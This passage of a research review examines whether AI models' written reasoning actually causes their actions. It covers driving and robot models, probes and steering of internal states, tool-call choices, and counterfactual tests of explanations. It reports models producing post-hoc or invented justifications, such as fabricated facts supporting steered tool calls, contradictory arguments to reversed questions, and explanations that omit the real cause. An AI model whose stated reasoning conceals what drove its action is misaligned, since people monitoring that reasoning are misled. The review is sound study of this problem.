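Chembu and colleagues conclude that current driving models produce their reasoning "in parallel with, rather than upstream of" the path. In a parallel design such as *StellaVLA*'s, the component that computes the movement cannot read the text. A model can also read the text without using it. Replacing the text would have no effect in either case.

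OpenREAD's results contradict the parallel explanation. Its paths changed with the reasoning text once the images were hidden, so the text must have been able to influence them. When the images were available, the model apparently relied on those instead.

The parallel explanation doesn't fit the general-purpose models either. These models produced unusable paths when the researchers removed the reasoning text but kept the images and recent motion. Removing the text could not have had this effect if the models generated the path without access to it. The models seem to need some text in that position, but the five replacements all led to similar paths.

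The remaining model, Alpamayo-1.5, never changed its path when its reasoning text was replaced. For this model, Chembu and colleagues cite the paper on Alpamayo-R1, which Trinh and colleagues describe as writing its reasoning first and computing the path from it. So Alpamayo-1.5 was probably not designed to produce its reasoning and path in parallel. It may have learned to ignore the text, or the replacement may not have reached the part that computes the path, for example because the software reused internal states from the original reasoning. Checking whether those internal states changed with the text would show whether this fault occurred.

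The experiment therefore does not establish parallel generation for any of the four models. Establishing it requires tracing which component computes the path and what that component can read.

### When other inputs contain the same information

A driving model can plan almost as well without using its reasoning if its other inputs already contain enough information to choose a path. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained models to write their reasoning and then plan a path. The reasoning described the scene, analysed it and ended with a decision. The models received camera images, the planned route, and the car's current and earlier motion.

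When the researchers replaced the decision with an incompatible one from another driving situation, the model's scores hardly changed. Its score for matching a human driver's path fell from 92.56 to 92.39, and its driving simulation score from 92.38 to 92.17.

The other inputs probably explain much of this. A version trained with neither images nor reasoning scored 92.92 and 92.54, so the route and the car's motion were enough for high scores. A version that had images and reasoning but not the route or the car's motion scored only 54.56 and 79.19.

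In another test, the researchers mirrored the record of the car's past motion, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned turn also changed sides, but in every example they inspected, the reasoning still supported the original direction. The recorded motion could therefore affect the path without going through the text.

The replacement also changed only the final decision. The scene description and analysis above it still supported the original decision, and the model could have used them. Replacing all the reasoning would be a stronger test, and so would repeating the replacement on the version trained without the route and the car's motion.

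Trinh and colleagues made the same kind of change to the same robot's reasoning on different sets of tasks. In an earlier round of tests, swapping the objects in the text lowered success by 19.3 points on the ten tasks that share a scene, but by only 4.7 points on a set of longer tasks. Nearly every scene in the longer set has just one task, so the image alone is almost enough to identify the task. A small effect can therefore reflect the choice of tasks as much as the model.

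To reduce this problem, an experimenter can choose cases in which the other inputs don't determine the action. For example, it might be equally reasonable for a car to wait behind a parked van or to pass it. If the reasoning affects the action, changing the reasoning should have the largest effect in such cases. The result would apply to these cases but not to driving in general.

### Replacement text the model would never write

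A replacement can also change the action just because it is strange. After one swap, DeepThinkVLA's reasoning text included an instruction to turn a knob on the cream cheese. The training data presumably contained little text like this, so the model might fail because the text is unfamiliar rather than because it followed the text.

Trinh and colleagues tried several kinds of corruption, including random tokens and shuffled sentences, and found that swapping the objects did the most damage. This is some evidence that the strangeness of the corrupted text isn't the main cause of the damage. If it were, random tokens should have done more harm.

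Among five closely examined attempts to turn on the stove with swapped reasoning, the robot succeeded in the three where the text named something that was not in the scene, such as a basket. It failed in the two where the text named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and both times it acted on the cream cheese. Five attempts are far too few to settle this, but they suggest that tests using text that names absent objects may understate how far the text can redirect the robot.

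The way software inserts the text can also affect the action. In the experiments with DeepThinkVLA, the software accidentally doubled the markers around the inserted text. When the researchers put the model's own reasoning back at one moment of one task, the first movement changed by up to 0.024, compared with 0.092 for the largest part of the original shift in position. The doubled markers contain no information about the goal, so they can't explain why the robot pursued the right one. But they may have made the 47.8-point effect somewhat larger or smaller, and the researchers did not measure how they affected success.

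The most natural replacements are pieces of reasoning that the model itself wrote for similar inputs and that support a different action. They must also fit the current scene. A rationale about a pedestrian is a poor replacement on an empty motorway, because a model that checks its reasons against the image should disregard it.

### An effect on the action is not an effect on performance

Many of these studies report success rates or driving scores, which are easier to collect than action probabilities. But a score can stay the same while the actions change. If a car waits behind a parked van after one rationale and passes it safely after another, the text has changed the car's behaviour, but both drives may earn full marks.

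The scores from Song and colleagues therefore don't rule out small changes in the path, but they make large changes unlikely. The replacement decisions were incompatible with the situation, so following them should often have lowered the score. Comparing the planned paths directly would show how much the text changed them.

A change in score can also be a poor measure of how large an effect is. With swapped reasoning, DeepThinkVLA still succeeded in 76.5% of attempts, but it may have moved differently in many of them before reaching the goal. Comparing only the first movement after the replacement would separate the direct effect from the later changes it causes.

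Reasoning can affect an action without improving it. A model that always followed its reasoning would show a very large distance in these tests, but it would also act on every mistake in that reasoning. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between functional reasoning, which improves performance, and faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that produces the action. The paper notes that reasoning can be functional without being faithful.

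### Training a model to use its reasons

Some researchers have tried to make actions depend more on the text. Yin and colleagues first trained DeepThinkVLA to imitate written reasoning and recorded movements. They then used reinforcement learning in simulation, rewarding it for completing tasks and, to a small degree, for formatting the text correctly. The reward applied to each attempt's text and movements together, so training favored reasoning that led to good movements.

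To test the result, they changed how the robot's joints could move and measured how far success fell:

| Model | Fall in success |
|---|---|
| Earlier model without reasoning | 31.6 points |
| DeepThinkVLA, imitation only | 32.0 points |
| DeepThinkVLA after reinforcement learning | 24.4 points |
| The same trained model, with its reasoning hidden | 27.7 points |

Yin and colleagues conclude that imitation alone produced reasoning that played no part in adapting to the change, and that reinforcement learning made the reasoning useful. The evidence for the second claim is more direct, because hiding the text changed the result while the weights stayed the same. But the effect was modest. Reinforcement learning reduced the fall by 7.6 points, and 4.3 points of that improvement remained when the text was hidden, so more than half of it did not need the text.

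The first claim is based on similar drops in two different models, but the text could have had effects that cancelled out and so didn't show up in that comparison. Hiding the text in the version trained only by imitation would be a better test.

DeepThinkVLA lost 3.3 points when its reasoning was hidden, far less than the 47.8 points that the right text restored in the other experiment. The tests differ in many ways, but an especially important difference is that DeepThinkVLA still had a correct instruction to fall back on, while the robot in the other experiment had a wrong instruction and had to get the goal from the text. Deleting a rationale measures how well the system manages without it, which can be quite different from how strongly a wrong or corrected rationale would steer it.

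Foutter and colleagues tried to make a driving model's reasoning more faithful by rewarding consistency. The model describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names it and then plans a path. They trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check whether these steps agree with one another and with the camera image, and used the results as a reward. On driving data from Germany, 61.4% of outputs passed every check, compared with 43.4% for a version rewarded for accurate paths. The version rewarded for consistency had an average path error about 4% higher.

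Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that an action can be consistent with the stated reasoning without depending on it. The consistency scores may also be inflated, because Pinocchio learned from the judgements of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same model that graded the results.

The researchers also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 images. The new model's reasoning and path both responded properly, and for the same reason, in 7.6% of cases (about five images), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo-1.5. These counts are too small to show a reliable difference. Even a larger difference would not show that the text had affected the path, because a changed image can alter the text and the path separately.

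Foutter and colleagues' definition of faithfulness contains a more direct test. If an experimenter changes the stated manoeuvre from keeping in lane to turning right, the path should turn right, whatever the image suggested. This definition is stricter than causal faithfulness because it requires the image to affect the action only through the text. DeepThinkVLA would not meet it, since its instruction also appears to influence its movements directly. Foutter and colleagues consider it generally impractical to train on such changes directly, but making them on a sample of scenes before and after training would show whether rewarding consistency between text and action had also made the action depend more on the text.

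## Checking whether the choice was made before the reasoning

Replacing the reasoning text shows whether an action depends on it, but not which action the model was likely to take before it wrote anything. A reason-first agent may be very likely to give a refund as soon as it has processed the complaint, and then write three sentences of reasoning that end in a refund. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) calls reasoning "post-hoc" when a model generates it after the conclusion is established.

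### Predicting the action from internal states

Sometimes a likely answer is visible in a model's internal states before the reasoning starts. *MicroLens* gives an example using a tool that translates these states into words. At the question mark, the tool ranked "Canberra" first, well before the model wrote "Australia" in its reasoning.

To look for an early choice across many cases, experimenters use a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal states as its input:

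1. Run the model on many cases, let it reason as usual, and note which action it takes.
2. For each case, save the internal state h (the list of numbers at one layer) at the last token before the reasoning. If the model has hidden reasoning, this token must come before the hidden text.
3. On some of the cases, train the probe to predict the action from h.
4. Test the probe on the remaining cases.
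5. Train another classifier on the input text alone, and compare the two.

A probe can be as simple as a difference between two averages:

w = (average h before refunds) − (average h before replacements).

The probe gives a new case a high score if the case's internal state points in the same direction as w. Researchers usually report the AUC (also written AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case that ended in a refund scores higher than a randomly chosen case that didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

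The last step matters because the model computes h from the input. If the shop's agent refunds nearly every complaint that contains the word "broken", a probe can score well just by detecting that word. A probe that clearly beats a good input-only classifier suggests that the model has already computed part of the choice.

### Pushing the state along the probe's direction

A successful probe shows that h contains information about the action, but the model may not use that information. Steering tests this by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the internal state,

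h′ = h + αw,

where α sets the strength and its sign sets which action the push favours. The experimenter then lets the model continue and checks whether the action changes. A strong push in any direction can disrupt a model, so the experimenter also needs to try unrelated directions of the same length.

Where the experimenter applies the push also matters. A push only at the last token before the reasoning changes the early state, and the model then generates the reasoning and the action without further intervention. If the experimenter repeats the push at every later token, it also acts directly on the reasoning and on the tokens that state the action, so a changed action is weaker evidence that the early state determined it.

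### Tool choices in "Therefore I am. I Think"

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, applied both methods to the choice between calling a tool and replying without one. They tested the reasoning models Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on the When2Call and BFCL benchmarks. The best probes predicted the choice before the first reasoning token with an AUC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three.

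The predictions got worse about 5% of the way into the reasoning and were almost perfect by its end. The early predictions matched those at the end in over 80% of cases, so the reasoning may have changed some choices.

The main results don't include an input-only classifier, and one might have done well. Some When2Call requests come with no tools at all, and part of the BFCL set pairs requests with tools that don't fit them. In both cases, the input alone makes a tool call unlikely.

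For steering, the researchers took 100 new cases for each direction. These are the shares of choices that changed at the strongest setting:

| Model and benchmark | From a tool call to none | From no call to a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of the choices, so the effect is specific to tool calls. But the researchers steered both while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote, so the results don't show that the state before the reasoning settled the choice. With reasoning switched off, steering changed only 18% to 29% of Qwen3-4B's choices. We wouldn't expect reasoning to make a choice easier to change if the choice were fixed beforehand, so some of the steering probably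 worked through the text the model wrote.

In one case, a user said "play baby Shark" and the only available tool could set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play songs. When steered, it reasoned that the user might want the song played, and so "the correct action is to set the volume to 100".

Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged how the reasoning had changed. They agreed on 161 of the cases in which steering added a tool call. In 108 of these, the reasoning contained invented facts, values or user intentions that supported the call, and in 48 it mentioned an obstacle and then dismissed it. The judges also agreed on 88 of the cases in which steering removed a call. In these, the reasoning mostly wavered, grew longer and more hesitant, or argued fluently for the new choice, and it contained invented support in only four. The judges had access to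 the direction of the steering, which may have influenced their labels.

An invented reason can still cause an action. Before making the call, the steered model wrote an argument for setting the volume, and it might not have made the call without that argument.

### Answers that models favour in advance

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied yes-or-no questions with five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The probes' AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of 20 combinations of model and task. The researchers also took 50 correct answers from each combination and changed the reasoning text, either deleting it or editing it to imply the opposite answer. These are the ranges across the five models:

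| Task | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed by deleting the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Judging sports statements | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The anachronism results are the most instructive because they show that a model can strongly favor an answer early on and still change it. The probes predicted the answer almost perfectly, and the models seldom needed their reasoning to reach it, yet misleading reasoning changed most of the answers.

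The probes did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning tended to help the most. Gemma 2 9B, for instance, got 65.4% of those questions right without reasoning and 89.6% with it. We would expect this if the models worked out more of the answer as they wrote.

Steering along the probe's direction changed answers more often than steering in unrelated directions for every model and task. It changed the answer in over 50% of cases, according to the conference abstract, Cox and colleagues' *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*. That rate means little without the comparison, because a model pushed into guessing between two options will also change about half its answers. The rate for strong steering in unrelated directions did generally level off at around 50%. The gap between the two kinds of steering was clearest in the two largest models.

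Some of the steered reasoning supported the wrong answer with a false claim, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Some gave true facts and then a conclusion that didn't follow. But in a random sample of 200 steered responses, 108 had both faults according to a judge model, which means much of the reasoning was incoherent.

Cox and colleagues applied the push at every token after the prompt, including those that state the answer, so they acknowledge that it may have partly acted on the answer directly. The push also never changed the state that the probe had used, which comes just before the first of these tokens. The experiment therefore shows that the direction affects the answer, but not that this earlier state determines it.

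The results may also not carry over to models trained to reason at length. On the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, the probes had an AUC above 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering had barely more effect than steering with unrelated directions. The type of model also mattered in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, by Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues. On commonsense and analytical questions, models that had learned to reason from another model's output relied heavily on their reasoning, while the reasoning of instruction-tuned models and other reasoning models was often post-hoc.

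### Needing a tool and calling one

A probe can also detect something close to the choice, such as whether the model needs a tool, rather than the choice itself. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six Qwen3 and Llama models tasks that ranged from easy sums to questions about invented facts. They labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed it without one. Probes predicted this label before the model wrote anything, with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.96. They also did well among tasks of similar difficulty, so they weren't just separating easy tasks from hard ones.

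Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, although it could usually have answered directly. Its internal state contained good information about whether it needed a tool, but that information didn't determine whether it called one. So the study is not evidence that the models had chosen in advance.

Asking the models to reason, before acting, about whether they needed a tool helped only partly. It made the Llama models much worse, because they wrote that they would call a tool and then failed to produce a valid call. Sun and colleagues got better results by using the probe to choose an opening sentence for the response, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Across the six models, this cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%.

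Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, looked for an internal direction that causes a model to call a tool. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept the pairs where the model called a tool for one request but not the other. In Qwen3-8B, they averaged the difference in internal state between the paired requests, measured at layer 24 on the last prompt token. On 200 new pairs, adding this average difference to the model's internal state made it call a tool for every "discuss"-type request, and subtracting it stopped every call for the "write"-type requests.

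The researchers had selected pairs with a clear contrast, so the perfect scores on those pairs are weaker evidence than they seem. A harder test used long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools. The same direction, still taken from the coding requests, stopped 36.7% of tool calls and produced calls in 70.0% of turns that would otherwise have been text. A random direction changed at most 1.5%. The researchers found a similar mechanism in all seven models they tested.

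Gong and colleagues changed the state at only one position in one layer, so their result is cleaner evidence of control than the other steering studies provide. But they ran Qwen3-8B without reasoning, and the call was the first thing it wrote. The result shows that the state before the output can control an immediate call, but not whether it would still do so after several paragraphs of reasoning.

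### Contradictory answers to reversed questions

An early preference can also show up in a model's behaviour alone. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" The correct answers to each pair are opposite, but models sometimes gave the same answer to both questions, with a plausible argument each time.

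For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that places on different continents can't be compared like this and again answered no, this time wrongly. It answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs and to the second in 126 of 200.

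The researchers ran each question ten times. They counted a pair only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no on that type of question in general, and its errors went in that direction:

| Model | Year of release | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2024 | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 6.54% |
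| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2025 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 2025 | 0.04% |

An earlier version of *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* gave much higher rates, such as 16.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the revised rates should replace them. The 2026 revision covers only older models, so its rates may not hold for current ones. The rates also may not have kept falling, since some newer models in the study did worse than their predecessors.

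The contradictions suggest that a bias towards yes or no shaped the arguments. The wording of a question might instead change which facts the model recalls, and those facts might then lead to the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues consider this less likely, partly because their probes found some of the bias in the models' internal states before the reasoning began, but they have not established the direction of causation.

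Even if the bias came first, the argument may have contributed to the answer. A model biased towards answering "no" might write an argument for "no" that conceals the bias, then rely on that argument when it answers.

### A predictable action may still depend on the reasoning

Suppose an agent has to work out 17 × 6 + 5. Anyone can predict that it will answer 107, even if it gets there only by writing out each step. With r as the reasoning, the probability of action a is

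p(a | x) = Σ p(r | x) · p(a | x, r),

where the sum covers every text the model might write. This probability is close to 1 if the model ignores its reasoning. It is also close to 1 if the model depends on its reasoning completely and every likely text leads to the same action. A high AUC doesn't distinguish between these cases, and easy questions produce both.

This may be why models often give the same answer with and without reasoning when a question is easy for them. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that the two answers matched mostly on questions where the model already had a strong belief.

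On harder questions, a model may not have the answer until later in its reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped two Qwen 2.5 models after each step of their reasoning on school mathematics problems and asked for the answer. After the first step, the models could give fewer than 4% of the correct answers.

A simple check is to run the same prompt many times. The model's state before the reasoning is the same in every run, because the model computes it from the same prompt. If the agent issues a refund in 70 of 100 runs and sends a replacement in the other 30, that state can't explain why the runs ended differently. The difference must come from tokens sampled later, in the reasoning or in the action itself.

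Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, gives a possible example of an early preference that later changed. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 85% to 100% of sampled runs, depending on the prompt. Jo then used another model to interpret Qwen3-8B's internal states. In five of six runs that ended in "drive", the interpretation just before the recommendation was still "walk". The sample is tiny, and the interpreting model was unreliable, since it identified "drive" in only three of the six runs even when given the internal states for the recommendation itself.

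A further problem with probes used partway through the reasoning is that they may seem to find a decision when they are detecting only the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that a model about to write an option's name must already represent that name. On puzzles with several candidate answers, they trained probes on Qwen3.5-4B's states just before it mentioned a wrong candidate. The probes identified that candidate 96.6% of the time but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing.

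This doesn't always happen. Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on general knowledge questions with a different kind of probe and found the final answer much easier to predict than the next candidate. Recording the model's state before the reasoning starts largely avoids the problem, unless the reasoning opens by naming an option.

One can also check what the model itself would answer at each point in its reasoning. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), the model's answer changed considerably during the reasoning and usually became stable and correct only near the end. A model can also commit to an answer partway through. The probe in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) classifies each sentence of the reasoning by whether the model has no guess yet, an intermediate guess or its final one.

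### Combining probes with text replacement

Probes and text replacement answer different questions, so an experimenter should use both on the same cases:

| Probe before the reasoning | Replacing the reasoning | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the action | Rarely changes the action | The model had largely settled the action in advance |
| Predicts the action | Often changes the action | The model had an early preference that its reasoning could overturn |
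| Doesn't predict the action | Often changes the action | The model worked out the action while reasoning |
| Doesn't predict the action | Rarely changes the action | The probe missed something, or the model disregarded the new text |

Replacing text in a model's reasoning may understate how much the model depends on that text, because the model may normally use its working and stop relying on it only when something looks wrong. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers step by step, and changed single digits in its working. On average, the next result followed the changed digit in only 39.3% of cases. When the model could continue freely, it explicitly corrected the error in 73.3% of 60 examples that the researchers checked by hand.

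The replacement also shouldn't state the action. *The Last Word Often Wins* found that models given a completed piece of reasoning tend to copy the answer written in it rather than follow the steps.

Steering and text replacement can also be combined to find out whether an early preference acts through the reasoning. Suppose the experimenter pushes the shop agent's state towards a replacement, only at the last token before the reasoning, on 100 complaints that usually end in refunds. These are made-up results:

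| State before the reasoning | Reasoning text | Refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The agent's own | 90 |
| Steered | What the agent then writes | 30 |
| Steered | The original text, put back | 80 |
| Original | The text written after steering | 35 |

Steering removes 60 refunds when the agent can write new reasoning, but only 10 when the original reasoning is put back. Most of the early state's influence therefore passes through the written reasoning, and the last row supports this conclusion. If the third row had also shown 30 refunds, the early state would have controlled the action regardless of the written reasoning.

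Both texts should stop before they name the action, and the experimenter should repeat the test with a random push of the same strength.

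## Testing whether an after-the-fact explanation is accurate

An explanation written after an action can still describe the action's causes correctly. To test whether it does, experimenters change the input or the action itself and see how the explanation changes. Replacing the explanation's text can't test this, because the action has already happened.

### How a late explanation could be right

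Suppose the online shop's agent issues a refund and then writes its reason. As it writes, it can read the numbers it stored while it processed the complaint and chose the refund. If those numbers show that the word "broken" made a refund more likely, the agent can say so.

But the agent can also read the name of the tool it has just called. It learned from its training text what usually justifies a refund, so it can write "The mug arrived broken" to fit the complaint and the action, regardless of why it issued the refund. It might also work through the complaint again as it writes. The same weights would be processing the same complaint, so the second attempt could easily rely on the same facts as the first. The explanation would then be accurate without drawing on any record of the original choice.

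The stored numbers are also an incomplete record. Each layer takes input only from the layer below, so later positions can't use what the model computes in its last layer. This makes it hard for the model to report anything that affects the choice very late in the computation.

In some systems, the part that writes the explanation cannot read the relevant record. Examples are the separate explanation model in Jang and Lukasiewicz's predict-then-explain design and *TacitVLA*'s main model, which cannot read the computed movement. Such explanations can still be accurate, but only through a good guess or a similar computation.

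### Inserting a word into the input

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, introduced a test that doesn't require access to the model's internal states:

1. Run the system on an input and record its action.
2. Insert a word into the input and run the system again from the start.
3. If the action changes, check whether the new explanation mentions the word.

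The inserted word made the difference between the two actions, so an accurate explanation of the new action should mention it.

In one example, a classifier read that a man in a black suit was playing an instrument, and had to decide whether this supported the sentence "A tall person in a suit." It answered "neutral", because not all men are tall. When the researchers changed the sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit", the classifier answered "contradiction", which is reasonable for a man in a black suit. But its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the colour.

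The researchers tested four designs built on T5, a small language model by today's standards, on three sets of questions. They tried several insertions for each question, some random and some written by a model trained to find words that change the label. For 31% to 59% of the questions, depending on the design and the question set, at least one inserted word changed the label but was missing from the explanation. These figures come from a search for failures, so they don't estimate how often ordinary explanations are wrong.

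The same paper also tests whether the stated reasons are enough to produce the label. One classifier gave the label "neutral" with the explanation that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. The researchers turned that explanation into a new question, asking whether "People are talking" implies "They are having a chat." The classifier answered yes, contradicting its explanation. On this type of question, the researchers could build new inputs from about 40% to 45% of the explanations, and roughly a fifth of those inputs led to a different label.

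### Scoring the explanations

Suppose an experimenter makes many insertions. For insertion i, let I_i be 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't, and let E_i be 1 if the new explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't. The Counterfactual Test (CT) gives the share of label-changing words that the explanations mention:

CT = Σ E_i I_i / Σ I_i.

(Atanasova and colleagues report the opposite share, the words left out.) The phi-CCT, which Siegel and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the correlation between the two lists:

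phi-CCT = corr(E, I).

It is above zero if explanations mention words that changed the label more often than words that didn't, and 1 if they mention exactly the words that changed it. Here is a made-up example with 200 insertions:

| | Word mentioned | Word not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label changed | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Label unchanged | 64 | 96 | 160 |
| Total | 94 | 106 | 200 |

The CT score is 30/40 = 0.75, which sounds good. But the explanations also mention 40% of the words that made no difference. For a table like this, the correlation is

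(30 × 96 − 10 × 64) / √(40 × 160 × 94 × 106) ≈ 0.28.

A mention therefore gives a reader only modest evidence that a word mattered.

A model could get a perfect CT score of 1 by repeating the whole input as its explanation, because it would mention all 40 words that changed the label. It would also mention the other 160, so the numerator of the correlation would be 40 × 0 − 0 × 160 = 0. The denominator would also be zero, which makes the correlation strictly undefined, but an experimenter would count it as zero. A model that mentioned a random 80% of inserted words would also score higher on the CT than the example, at about 0.80, while its correlation would be close to zero.

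Real explanations can have the same problem. In 2024, Siegel and colleagues tested Llama 2 models using an earlier version of the correlation, the CCT. It replaces I_i with the total variation distance between the label probabilities before and after the insertion, so a large shift counts for more than a small one. These are the results for the largest model, with 70 billion weights:

| Questions | Label-changing words mentioned, action-first | CCT, action-first | CCT, reason-first |
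|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 70.7% | 0.411 | 0.304 |
| Commonsense, five options | 75.9% | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Which of two sentences defies common sense | 30.0% | 0.172 | 0.238 |

The explanations for the five-option questions look best on the CT and worst on the correlation. They tended to be wordy and to repeat much of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not the words mattered.

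### The 75-model study

The 2025 study by Siegel and colleagues covered 75 models from 13 families, the newest from early 2025, ranging from half a billion to more than 70 billion weights. The researchers inserted random adjectives and adverbs, had a language model rate how natural the results sounded, and kept the 5% rated most natural. They tested 20,000 insertions on each of three question sets, with prompts that varied the order of answer and explanation. For models tuned to follow instructions, they also varied the requested length and whether the prompt included sample explanations. The models always chose their most likely token, so random sampling could not change a label.

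One question described an older man sweeping the ground while another person entered a building, and asked whether the man was outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%, explaining that he could be sweeping inside. When the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", the model switched to "entailment", with a probability of 93.8%, and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. The second explanation contradicted the first and did not mention the added word that had changed the answer.

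Larger models did better within each family, and models that answered more questions correctly also had more faithful explanations on every measure. On these tasks, explanations written after the answer were generally about as informative as those written before it, and explaining first generally didn't improve the answers. Siegel and colleagues suggest that the models didn't need to reason in advance to answer these questions. The result may not hold for tasks that require such reasoning, such as long calculations.

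The correlation also depends on how often insertions change the label. If explanations mention 75% of the important words (those that change the label) and 40% of the unimportant ones, the phi-CCT is 0.28 when a fifth of insertions change the label, but 0.07 when one in a hundred does. With Qwen2.5-72B, 1.4% of insertions changed the label on one question set. The researchers therefore also propose F-AUROC. They ask a model for explanations of different lengths and, for each length, plot the share of important words mentioned against the share of unimportant ones. The area under the curve is 0.5 if mentions carry no information and 1 if they separate the words perfectly. The example above would give 0.675 regardless of how rare the important words were.

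A good score doesn't show how a model arrived at its explanations. On commonsense questions, the reason that sounds most natural to people is often the one that determines a capable model's answer. A model that has only learned to write natural-sounding reasons could therefore score well without using any information from its earlier computation. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest trying questions that a model could answer in several equally sensible ways.

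*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) objects that such tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together, rather than faithfulness to its inner workings. This is a good reason not to read too much into a pass. A failure still shows that the explanation left out an insertion that changed the answer.

Some failures are false alarms. The computer check searches for the inserted word or a close form of it, so an explanation that uses a synonym fails. An explanation can also pass wrongly, for example by mentioning the word only to call it irrelevant. The test can also miss a real cause. If a complaint already contains one sufficient reason for a refund, adding a second may not change the decision, even if the agent uses both.

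Another test is to hide the input words that a model says mattered and see whether its label changes. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, tried this with models such as Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. They found the models' own choices of words less faithful than those of technical methods that calculate each word's influence from attention or gradients. But *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* found that two popular technical methods, LIME and SHAP, can also produce explanations that depend on the output rather than on how the input led to it.

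### Giving the model an action it did not choose

A forced-action test checks how far an explanation just follows the action the model can see. The experimenter takes complaints that the shop's agent nearly always answers with a refund, swaps the refund for a call to `send_replacement`, and lets the agent explain the action. An agent that used its record of the complaint might write that a refund would have been better, while one that wrote only to fit the action would defend the replacement.

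The agent cannot know that someone else wrote the action. An autoregressive model's internal states are identical whether the model sampled `send_replacement` or the experimenter typed it. In symbols,

p(r | x, do(a)) = p(r | x, a)

for any action a that the agent could have sampled. But its stored numbers may still show that a replacement was unlikely. The test therefore shows whether the agent uses such information when it explains an action that doesn't fit.

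If the agent defends the replacement action every time, a fluent defence is no evidence that it had any reason to choose that action. Its ordinary explanations could still be accurate, because the most natural justification for a refund may also be what caused it. As in tests that replace the reasoning text, the experimenter should also run a control that puts the original action back.

The inserted action should look like the agent's own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that a model tended to stick with its earlier answer when that answer was visible. The effect disappeared when the researchers told the model that the answer came from another model. It then switched answers 33.2% of the time with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, not a significant difference.

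*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which the models could not have had a reason for their particular choice. The researchers asked two models to choose secretly from ten numbered options. Nothing in the text recorded a choice, and each model's runs all had the same transcript at this point, and so the same internal state. When the models later had to name their choice, their answers varied across the options, and their explanations changed to fit whichever option they had named.

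The random draw alone determined whether a run ended in option 3 or option 7, so any explanation of why the model preferred 7 to 3 was invented. The researchers also ran a version in which the text stated a secret choice and a reason for it beforehand. The models then gave that reason, which shows that they could report a reason when their context contained one.

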